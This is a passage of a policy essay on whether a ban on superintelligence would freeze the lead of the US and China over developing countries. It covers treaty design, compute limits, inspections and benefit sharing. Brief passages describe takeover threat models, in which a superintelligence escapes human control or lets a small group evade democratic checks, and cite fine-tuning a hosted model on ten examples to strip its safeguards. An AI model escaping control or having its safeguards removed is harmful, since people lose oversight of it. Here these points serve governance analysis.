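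The Gulf states have already solved much of their access problem with money and diplomacy. They can sign appeals for testing because they expect to own data centres that others will want to use, and helping to set standards protects that investment. Campaign groups from the South oppose much of what these governments are trying to build, partly because data centres need land, energy and water, though a finance minister may welcome the same projects as foreign investment.

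African governments also differ in their capacity to take part in AI governance. Kihaki's *African leaders push for greater say in global AI rules* describes leaders increasingly taking the continent's digital plans to the UN as a common cause. But in 2024 Kenya became the only African founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, while many of its neighbours have no public body that could test a model. If a treaty gave Africa one seat on a technical council, Kenya or South Africa would probably fill it, and Congo could again receive standards written by others.

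Rich countries share some of these complaints. Macron told the General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and large language models, and that countries should be able to audit models "rather than depend on a handful of private actors", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). France has companies that can attempt this. Most of Africa would need outside money to build regional computing power, and the funder would gain some of the influence that the project was meant to remove.

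### China's claim to speak for the South

China has courted developing countries more consistently than any other AI power. In July 2024 it persuaded the UN General Assembly to adopt a resolution, sponsored by more than 140 states, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai and unveiled the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China promoted to the Global South. Chen describes the accompanying offer as training and infrastructure, combined with a bid for more influence over global rules.

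China's defenders can point out that its companies publish the weights of many of their strongest models. A university in Nairobi can download one and keep using it even if the Chinese or US government later restricts access, which addresses the complaint about dependence. China also prefers the UN as the main forum, which suits developing countries because each has a vote in the General Assembly.

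In a statement in Geneva, Southern campaign groups blamed "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations" for dominating AI and did not treat the Chinese ones as allies. Schoemaker suggests that China's approach sounds fairer than the West's but still involves asking countries to align themselves. Users of a published model still need someone to supply the chips that run it, and the company can stop publishing newer versions.

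Other developing countries have not accepted China as their spokesman either. India chaired its own meeting of Global South countries in September and intends to make AI part of its partnerships with them. Kenya and South Africa signed the European-led appeal, but China did not. Even Enkhbayar, speaking in Shanghai, said Mongolia was ready to cooperate with other countries "including China", rather than with China alone. China is also not a natural champion for those who want power in the UN shared more widely, because it holds one of the five vetoes Ruto complained about.

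China's interests are closest to those of poorer countries on access and participation, but they diverge over limits on the most capable models. China would have to restrain its own frontier companies, while Congo or Bangladesh would be asking for limits on other countries' companies. A poor country that wanted a ban on superintelligence would therefore have to press China as hard as the United States, and could not expect China to argue for one on its behalf.

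## Whether a ban on superintelligence would freeze the leaders' advantage

If a poor country persuaded the United States and China to accept a ban on superintelligence, it might remain behind them for good. But it could also fall permanently behind without a ban, if one power built a superintelligence and used it to stop everyone else. A fair judgement of the ban has to weigh these outcomes against each other, because the world will not stay as it is today if there is no ban.

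### Lock-in by rule and lock-in by victory

Technological lock-in happens when a rule or event makes the present ranking of technological powers hard to change. A ban would cause lock-in by rule if it stopped other countries from closing the gap while the leaders kept what they had. Lock-in by victory would happen if a bid for superintelligence succeeded and the winner could stop anyone else from attempting it.

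According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a state with superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough superiority to overcome any opposition. It could then shut down all other AI programmes by force and make its dominance permanent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that such a state could take the world "from anarchy to hierarchy". Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean only that no authority stands above states.

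Some people who dislike the idea of a freeze also worry about this prospect. The Indian writer Mithun MK thought a pause without wider access to AI would preserve the existing hierarchy, but he still wanted a pause. A country held back by a treaty can complain, bargain for better terms or leave, but it might have none of these options against a power that had already won the race to superintelligence. As the only owner of a superintelligence, that power could limit who invents anything important, which is a much broader restriction than the five nuclear-weapon states' attempt to limit who could have one kind of weapon.

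It is far from certain that winning a race to superintelligence would lock in the winner's advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that a decisive advantage is possible. One is that the winner would have to reduce the harm from a retaliatory attack to a level it could accept. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks rivals could find countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to make any lead short-lived.

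These doubts should reassure China more than Brazil or Kenya, which have much smaller spy services and no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. *Demonstrating Restraint* uses the word "trampling" for the fear that the United States would use such an advantage to threaten another country's survival, and a state could do that to a weak country even if it couldn't defeat a strong one.

The winner might also be a small group rather than a whole country. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* points out that a small group that controlled a superintelligence could escape democratic checks or stage a coup. If nobody could control it, the system itself might end up in charge, and the leading state would lose its position along with everyone else.

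### Three designs

Whether a ban freezes the ranking depends largely on which of these designs governments choose:

- **An exemption for leaders.** The leaders may continue and others may not. This resembles the NPT, and it would help the leaders even more, because they could go on towards superintelligence while everyone else stood still.
- **An equal limit.** Nobody may train a model above a certain capability. In practice the limit would probably be on compute, since inspectors can measure that before anyone has built the model.
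- **An equal limit with concessions.** The leaders accept the same limit and must also give something up, such as some of their computing power.

A limit on the leaders alone would be more favorable to developing countries, but it would not prevent superintelligence for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

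### A worked example

Suppose three invented countries, Alder, Birch and Cedar, can use 1,000, 100 and 1 units of compute a year for training, and each doubles its capacity every year. Alder's best existing model took 500 units to train and Birch's took 60. Cedar has never trained one. A ban then limits new training runs to 10 units each. After four years, even Cedar would have 16 units a year, so all three countries could carry out a run of the maximum legal size, 10 units.

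| Rule | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 16,000 | 1,600 | 16 |
| Alder exempt | 16,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Equal limit | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Equal limit, and Alder gives Cedar 9 units a year | 10 | 10 | 10 (from the first year) |

Without a ban, Cedar never catches up, because all three countries grow at the same rate and Alder stays 1,000 times ahead. A ban that exempts Alder widens the gap. Birch suffers most from that ban, since it could otherwise have trained a model 160 times larger.

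The equal limit binds Alder and Birch from the first day but binds Cedar only from the fourth year. By then Cedar can train anything Alder can legally train. Alder could let Cedar reach that point in the first year by giving up less than one per cent of its capacity.

Alder would still keep several advantages under the equal limit:

- **Its old model.** At 500 units, it is 50 times over the limit, and Cedar may never legally train one like it.
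- **Its chips.** Alder can use 16,000 units of compute to run models, while Cedar has 16. Even with equally good models, Alder could have 1,000 times as many copies at work.
- **Its factories and experts.** If the ban collapsed after four years, Alder could repeat its 500-unit run in about 11 days. Cedar would need just over five years, even if its capacity went on doubling.
- **Its secrets.** Alder might have an unreleased model that took 900 units. Birch would then be agreeing to a larger permanent gap than it knew about.

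The old model is the clearest case of a rule locking in the leaders' advantage. A limit of 500 units would let Cedar match it legally, but only after nine years of doubling, and everyone could train models much closer to whatever is dangerous. A low limit is safer and easier for a newcomer to reach, but more of the leaders' existing models would exceed it, and newcomers could not legally match those.

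### Three months behind

By some measures, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only a little behind closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. In Raschka's (2026) comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China. It scored 337 on an index of several tests, a level that a closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model scored 368. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

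Other estimates are somewhat larger. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Public tests may therefore overstate open models' abilities. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of American export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's output).

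The three-month lag is temporary only if progress continues. If a ban had stopped all training on 3 December, nobody would have reached 368 in March, and the gap between 337 and 368 would have become permanent, at least for the general-purpose models that the ban covered.

Even so, this gap would be much smaller than the one the NPT froze between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. But Raschka measured only released models, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Other governments would need to know about those private models before they could judge how large a gap a ban would freeze.

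The small gap is also a poor measure of what most countries can build. Kenya can download a model made in Beijing, but its own developers would need more than three months to make an equal one. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, regards open weights as one of the best routes to independent AI for the Global South because most of these countries lack the chips to train large models. If a ban stopped Chinese companies from training better models, countries that rely on those companies' open weights would stop receiving better models too.

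### Seven per cent of the largest data centre

The gap in compute is much larger than the gap in models. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite pictures of cooling equipment to estimate the computing power of one of China's biggest AI data centres. Their estimate is equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and they expect the Chinese site to stay far behind until at least 2028.

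How much this matters under a ban depends on the limit. One H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so 81,000 of them can perform about 8 × 10^19. Dividing a training limit by that speed gives the shortest time in which Horinger could reach it:

- At 10^24 operations, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, Horinger would need about three and a half hours and Colossus 2 about 15 minutes.
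- At 10^28 operations, the limit in Sundeep Waslekar's "inverse NPT", Horinger would need about four years and Colossus 2 about three and a half months.

Real training runs are slower because chips never work at full speed, but the comparison would be much the same. China's smaller data centre is hardly a handicap in training a single model under the low limit, but under the high limit the United States could reach the limit years before China. Waslekar's ceiling gives developing countries more freedom but also gives the leaders more room to use their advantage.

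Neither limit would do much for a country with hardly any AI chips. By the figures Gomes cites, the United States had roughly three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance (the computing power of large groups of AI chips) and China had about 15 per cent, which left about a tenth for everyone else. Just 30 countries had public cloud sites that offered such chips.

A training limit also doesn't restrict how many models a country can run. Colossus 2 could run about 14 times as many copies of the same model as Horinger. The United States might run more AI under a ban than before, since companies could run models on chips they had reserved for training.

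The lead in chipmaking will probably last longer than any lead in models. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia, measured as the performance of each company's chips multiplied by the number it makes. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030 because Huawei cannot use the most advanced manufacturing processes. A limit on training would not cause this gap, but controls on chipmaking machines could preserve it, and they would restrict India or Brazil as well as China.

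### Falling costs

Falling prices help countries that are behind. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls about 75-fold a year when an ability is new, and less than 5-fold a year after two years.

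A hospital in a poor country could therefore afford AI in 2026 that only a rich company would have used widely in early 2025. But that is the price of running a model, not training one. Gomes argues that a country can run someone else's model cheaply without learning to make its own or to adapt one to its languages and laws.

Prices would probably fall more slowly under a ban. Chips could still get cheaper and suppliers could still compete, but some of the price decline presumably comes from newer models that do the same work with less computing. Scher and colleagues' draft would restrict much of the research behind those models.

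Training a model of a given ability also takes fewer operations each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number falls threefold annually. To hold ability constant for five years at that rate, inspectors would have to cut a limit of 10^24 operations by a factor of 3^5, or 243, to about 4 × 10^21. Sixteen H100s could perform that many operations in three days.

Falling training costs would at first let Cedar do more with its few chips. Later, small computers in Cedar would become as dangerous as large ones in Alder, so the inspectors would come to Cedar. The ban would start by burdening a few giant data centres and then spread to universities and small companies everywhere.

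Better methods would also give some companies an advantage under an equal limit. If methods improved threefold a year, a company one year ahead could get three times as much out of the same legal training run, and a company three months ahead could get about 30 per cent more. The draft would allow only approved methods in larger runs, which could remove this advantage if the list of methods were public.

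### What happens when the ban ends

A temporary ban could preserve the leaders' advantage until the ban ended, when it would matter most. If Alder kept its chips, staff and secrets for twenty years and the ban was then lifted, it would start the race well ahead.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to study when two rival states would pause. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. In the paper's model, a state that races accepts a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a pause slows development to make it safer. If both states make the same choice, the one that is ahead is more likely to win, so a mutual pause favours the leader.

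Some invented odds show why the other state might refuse. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of building superintelligence first if both pause, and a 40 per cent chance if it alone races. Count a safe win as worth 1, losing the race as 0, and a catastrophe as a cost of C. If the danger arises only when the racing state wins, then:

- pausing is worth 0.1
- racing is worth 0.4 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

The lagging state would keep to the pause only if it thought a catastrophe would be at least four times as bad as victory would be good (C ≥ 4). The leader gains nothing by racing alone, because it already has a 90 per cent chance of victory if both pause. Racing would be worth at most 0.85 to it, even if success were certain and before counting the harm from a catastrophe.

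Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion", because the lagging state races while the leader pauses. They also find that a smaller prize for winning makes a pause easier to keep. In the invented example, if losing safely were worth 0.3 because the winner shared some of the benefits, the lagging state would stop racing once C passed 2.5. Fairer terms for the lagging state can thus make everyone safer, including the leader.

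In the model, a pause is a slower and safer way to continue, and one side could still win. A ban with inspectors and no fixed end would remove much of the temptation to race, since neither state would expect to win. But Roussel and colleagues also find that two states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. With a gap of three months between American and Chinese models, a ban would freeze relatively little inequality, but both countries may think they could win.

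### Before or after someone succeeds

A ban agreed today would need no exemption, because nobody is known to have a superintelligence. If a ban were agreed after someone had built one, it would probably have to exempt the owner, as the NPT exempted the five states that already had nuclear weapons.

Early agreement is also easier because governments do not yet know who will win. Once one side has won, it no longer has any reason to share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), suggest that the United States and China could promise to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits, whoever wins. They assume that a government would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything. This is reasonable if the share a country needs to survive and stay independent matters more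 to it than any further gains.

A bargain in which countries give up their chance of total victory offers little to Kenya, which has no such chance. An early ban would still protect Kenya from another country's victory, whether or not Kenya could ever have competed.

The nuclear precedent is a reason to doubt that early agreement is possible. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed only because the two superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. They doubt that the major powers will agree on AI until they share a view of what stability would mean. But governments cannot safely wait for a similar balance, because superintelligence might put one state in control or escape human control. The United States and China would have to recognise their shared danger before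 either had the technology.

Waiting would also make the rules more intrusive. Scher and colleagues point out that once a dangerous model exists, governments must control its use as well as the training of new ones. Locating all the chips would be harder too, because there would be more of them in more places.

A later ban might also freeze a larger gap. *Demonstrating Restraint* says that a small lead could compound, since better AI can help develop the next generation. Raschka's figures do not yet show a growing gap. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the closed models when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. In 2026, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. But a compounding lead would appear first in models that companies use privately for their own research, which these figures do not cover.

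### Whether today's leaders are already privileged

One objection to the argument from timing is that the leaders already have the best models, the chips and the factories. A ban that ignored this could apply the same rules to everyone and still favour them.

The objection is strongest for models that already exist. Scher and colleagues' draft lets companies keep using existing models that exceed its training limit, so the day it took effect would work like the NPT's cut-off date. A company that finished a large model the day before could use it indefinitely, but a company in India that was a month behind would have to stop training.

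This privilege is smaller than the one in the NPT, though, because no country would keep a superintelligence. The draft's limit on further training would also restrict how much owners could improve their old models. Some of the models over the limit are open-weight, so countries that never trained one also share in the advantage.

The leaders' chips and factories put them in a position more like Japan's under the NPT than America's. Because Japan can enrich uranium, it could build a bomb sooner than most countries. Likewise, Scher and colleagues admit that a country with AI chips might break the ban quickly and leave others little time to react. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. Scher and colleagues chose to leave the chips in place partly so that people could keep using existing AI.

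South Korea's resentment of Japan shows that this kind of privilege also causes trouble. But without a ban, the United States and China would still have their chips and factories, and they would also be free to use them to build a superintelligence.

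## Terms that could make such a norm reciprocal

A ban on superintelligence would stop the United States and China from building it but leave them with most of the world's AI chips and, in some drafts, vetoes. Other governments could reasonably ask for better terms than they got in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty set no deadline for disarmament, became permanent, and required inspections only of members without nuclear weapons. Those members had no say over when the inequality would end, and suppliers could withhold civil technology from them. An AI agreement could include a term to address each of these faults.

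### Duties with dates

Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no deadline, so nobody can say when the five nuclear-weapon states broke it. An AI agreement could set deadlines for the leading states. For example, the United States and China might have three months to declare their large clusters of AI chips and any unreleased models above the training limit, and six months to admit inspectors to every site. Other members' duties would begin once inspectors confirmed that both countries had complied.

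The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries to cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals by fixed dates and gave most developing countries ten years longer. A similar delay in an AI treaty would defeat the treaty's purpose if China could claim it as a developing country, so the treaty would have to identify the leading AI countries by the chips they own.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also recommends differentiated duties, with clear procedures modelled on the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes. However, the United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges in that system until the appeals body stopped working in 2019. To prevent similar obstruction, a penalty for missing a deadline should take effect automatically, for instance by suspending the vote of the state that missed it.

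This term would require the leaders to reveal secrets, because a full declaration would show each rival how far ahead or behind it was and where to aim in a war. The United States might also refuse to stop first while it suspected China of hiding chips. Both countries could instead move together in small steps, as Scher and colleagues describe in the staged version of their agreement.

### The same inspections for everyone

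Equal limits would already send most inspectors to the leading countries. Surprise inspections of suspected secret sites are the problem. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, either the United States or China could veto one. Once both approve an inspection, the inspected country has 24 hours to open the site, but no country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year. Because this cap is the same for every country, it could allow inspectors to visit every likely site in Kenya but only a small share of those in the United States.

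A fairer treaty could borrow the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that no single state can block an inspection. It could also set each country's annual limit on inspections in proportion to the number of chips it has, and send inspection results to every member.

AI companies would probably oppose inspections. Belfield notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. He suggests less intrusive checks, such as sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, which would show whether the chips are busy without revealing what they are computing.

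*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building training limits and licences into chips. This could reduce the need for site visits, but whoever issued the licences might be able to switch off another country's data centres. Developing countries would therefore need an international agency to issue the licences, and the US government may not want to give an agency that power over American companies.

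### How limits could end

Most proposals for limiting AI cover how the limits would start in much more detail than how they would end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) tries to fill this gap. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed specifies the conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose.

Finke recommends a five-year term. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. The signatories would have to agree to the conditions. If they failed to agree, they could extend the limits for two years or end the agreement.

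He grades possible ways of ending limits by several standards, including accuracy (whether the condition tracks the real danger) and verifiability (whether everyone can tell it has been met). The last column draws partly on problems he raises.

| Limits end when | Accuracy | Verifiability | Who could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period expires | Low | High | Developers who prepare to race on the day after |
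| Safety research and other preparations have advanced enough | High | Medium | Whoever appoints the experts who judge this |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | High | Anyone willing to stage an incident |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | A state whose membership is required and who stays out |

Finke considers accuracy the most important standard, which favours lifting limits when that is judged safe rather than on a set date. But someone has to make that judgement. Scher and colleagues suggest that world leaders may also want progress on unemployment and the concentration of power before they lift limits. American and Chinese officials could easily decide that power was spread widely enough when Brazilian and Nigerian officials disagreed.

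A member could leave Finke's agreement in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. If no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, he would not allow withdrawal at all. The right to leave is worth far more to a country with chips than to one without, so it would give Kenya little bargaining power.

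Renewal every five years would give other members back the regular chance they gave up in 1995 to demand progress. But if the whole agreement could lapse, refusing to renew it would endanger them as well as the leaders. A treaty could avoid this by letting the leaders' privileges expire while the ban continued automatically. American and Chinese vetoes, for example, might end after five years unless most other members voted to renew them. The two powers would dislike this because they could lose their vetoes but remain bound by the ban. They might accept it only if they feared a race more than being outvoted.

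### A vote for countries that build nothing

A mistaken decision to lift the limits could kill people everywhere, which is a good reason to give every country a say. Finke's example assumes that the signatories are the NATO countries and China, so India, Brazil and all of Africa would have no vote unless they joined later. He also suggests that if unanimity proved too hard, approval by a chosen group of signatories could be enough. This would make agreement easier, but the other signatories would again depend on the judgement of a few.

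*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), an early proposal for a single international AI project, would invite all countries to join a moratorium and share the benefits, while possibly restricting who could do the most advanced research. That restriction is defensible on safety grounds, but countries excluded from the research could still vote on whether it should resume, since voting doesn't require access to the technical details.

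The Montreal Protocol has a voting rule that an AI treaty could adapt. Members can tighten its controls by a two-thirds majority that includes most developing countries and most other members, and the change binds everyone. An AI treaty could require the same double majority to raise the training limit. Lowering the limit could be easier, since better training methods would require frequent cuts.

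The leaders would mainly object that countries with little AI could hold back new medicines or sell their votes for aid. Both are real risks. The American campaign of 1995 also shows that strong states can put pressure on voters, so a secret ballot would help. A treaty that said nothing about its own end might give small countries even more power on paper because, as Finke notes, the law of treaties lets members end such a treaty only if all of them consent. In practice, a leader that wanted to resume might break it.

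### What Atoms for Peace shared

On 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that nuclear powers share the technology's benefits by giving uranium and other fissile material from their stocks to an international agency. The agency would make the material available for medicine, farming and electricity, especially in "the power-starved areas of the world". Eisenhower hoped these contributions would also reduce the material available for bombs.

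The United States delivered much of the help but did not reduce its arsenal, which grew from just over 1,000 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960. It supplied research reactors and enriched uranium, trained foreign scientists and published much formerly secret research. The IAEA opened in 1957 but did not become the large store of fuel that Eisenhower had described, because Washington preferred to make separate agreements with dozens of countries.

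India received help with every stage of making plutonium:

- **The reactor.** Canada supplied a research reactor called CIRUS, which started up in 1960. The United States supplied heavy water, which the reactor needed to run.
- **The separation plant.** India finished a plant in 1964 to extract plutonium from spent fuel. It used methods that American scientists had published, and an American company helped with the design.
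- **The people.** More than a thousand Indian scientists and engineers trained at American nuclear facilities.

India promised in 1956 to use the CIRUS reactor and its heavy water only for peaceful purposes, but the agreements predated the IAEA and gave inspectors no right to check. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from the reactor and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. Canada had warned in 1971 that it would regard any such explosion as a breach, and it ended nuclear cooperation with India soon after the test.

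China's 1964 test mattered more than civil aid, which did not give India its motive for building a bomb. India's scientists might eventually have built one without help, and most countries that received American reactors never did. The United States also supplied India with two power reactors at Tarapur under safeguards, and India did not use their plutonium for its 1974 test. The mistake with the CIRUS reactor, which could make bomb material, was to supply it without any way to check how India used it.

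### Which AI benefits are safe to share

Several proposals, including Belfield's international agency, offer something like Atoms for Peace, the US program that shared civilian nuclear technology. Scher and colleagues suggest giving members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Some of these benefits would be much easier to divert to military use than others, as happened with CIRUS, the reactor Canada supplied to India for peaceful purposes, which produced the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test.

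| Benefit | Could it help someone build a banned model? | Safer way to share it |
|---|---|---|
| New medicines, crops and forecasts | Hardly | Publish them or license them cheaply |
| Use of existing models over the internet | Somewhat, because their output can train other models | Watch for bulk copying |
| AI chips | Yes, the same chips can run and train models | Keep them at monitored sites |
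| Downloadable model weights | Yes, and nobody can recall them | Share only models well below the dangerous level |
| Training methods | Yes | Teach people to use, adapt and test permitted models |

Chips most directly raise the problem seen with the CIRUS reactor, that equipment supplied for peaceful use can be diverted. A thousand H100s at full speed could perform 10^24 operations, the most that Scher and colleagues' draft allows for one training run, in about 12 days. A country that received them for its hospitals could break the ban within a month, so inspectors would have to monitor their use.

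The cost would be modest. A thousand chips each for fifty countries would cost around $1.6 billion at the 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip, plus buildings and electricity. Those 50,000 chips would have less computing power than China's Horinger data centre. Belfield mentions a French commission's proposal for a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing in developing countries, which could provide some of the money.

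Access to a hosted model is cheaper and easier to monitor. Gomes discusses subsidised, monitored cloud computing as a way to keep users on systems that auditors can see. But he also cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a hosted model's safeguards by training it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. Providers would therefore have to restrict such training as well as ordinary use.

The supplier can also end hosted access at any time. In *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*, Manthorpe describes panic among AI thinkers outside the United States after the Trump administration cut off access to Fable, an Anthropic model. Countries that have just watched this happen have little reason to trust a promise of access. The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan reduces the risk of a similar cutoff for nuclear power. An AI agency could own data centres in several regions and keep copies of permitted models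 there, so that no single government could switch them off.

Leading states might have commercial reasons to agree to share benefits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that benefit sharing could attract countries behind the frontier and help the leaders gain market share. But a government that receives American chips to run American models is mainly a customer. The offer becomes reciprocal only if the recipient can change suppliers and adapt the models to its own needs. The leaders may resist those terms because they would reduce their sales and influence, and they may also fear that chips will be smuggled to rivals.

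### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
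- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham says humans must always keep control of AI, which seems to rule out a superintelligence that nobody could control. But the published terms do not ban attempts to build one or limit training. They also set no duties with deadlines for the leading states, give other countries no votes, and include no provision for renewal and no promise of chips or models. Independent checks would fall most heavily on the leading companies, which is a start toward reciprocity. The clearest offer to other governments is help from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. That help could be useful to Kenya, but it would not give Kenya a say in setting the standards.

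ENIKOS's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of an analysis by Politico, describes Burnham's aim as uniting rich countries around common standards. This is an odd aim for the G20, whose members include India, Brazil, Indonesia and the African Union. Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20* reports that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had already asked the group in November 2025 for a global compact on AI, with human oversight, transparency and safety by design. Britain could have presented its plan as a response to Modi's proposal.

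Britain wants international agreement before it passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It therefore risks asking others to accept standards it has not yet imposed at home.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says the plan needs the United States and China on board. That will be difficult. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reported that Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies before the leaders' summit in Miami in December. The G20 already has an AI Prosperity Compact, with objectives such as apprenticeships and sharing good practice, but support for it is voluntary under the text published by the G20 Research Group. Britain may have left out harder terms to avoid an early refusal from the United States. It could still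 add votes and dates during 2027, because the compact is still only a proposal.

### Whether generous terms would take too long

Someone who thinks superintelligence may be a few years away could object that this bargaining would take too long. The history of the Law of the Sea Convention supports the objection. Diplomats negotiated it from 1973 to 1982, and its rules for mining the deep seabed would have obliged companies to share technology with developing countries. The United States refused to sign, largely because of the seabed rules. The convention took effect only in 1994, after negotiators agreed to drop the compulsory sharing, and the United States has still not joined.

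Many of the terms proposed here, such as a voting rule, equal inspections and an expiry date for vetoes, take no longer to write down than the unequal versions do, although leaders may take longer to accept them. Chips and data centres require money and construction, so they could follow later. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments likewise agreed the first cuts in 1987, before creating a fund to help developing countries in 1990. China and India joined only after that.

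The United States and China could also stop first and settle the wider terms afterwards. They would probably have a couple of years to negotiate before another country caught up. But the other members might again receive promises after the leaders had got what they wanted, as in 1995. To prevent this, the two powers could make their first agreement expire after two years unless a wider treaty replaced it, and pay for the first shared data centres at the start. The expiry date would put pressure on both to bargain, but the race could begin again if the talks failed.
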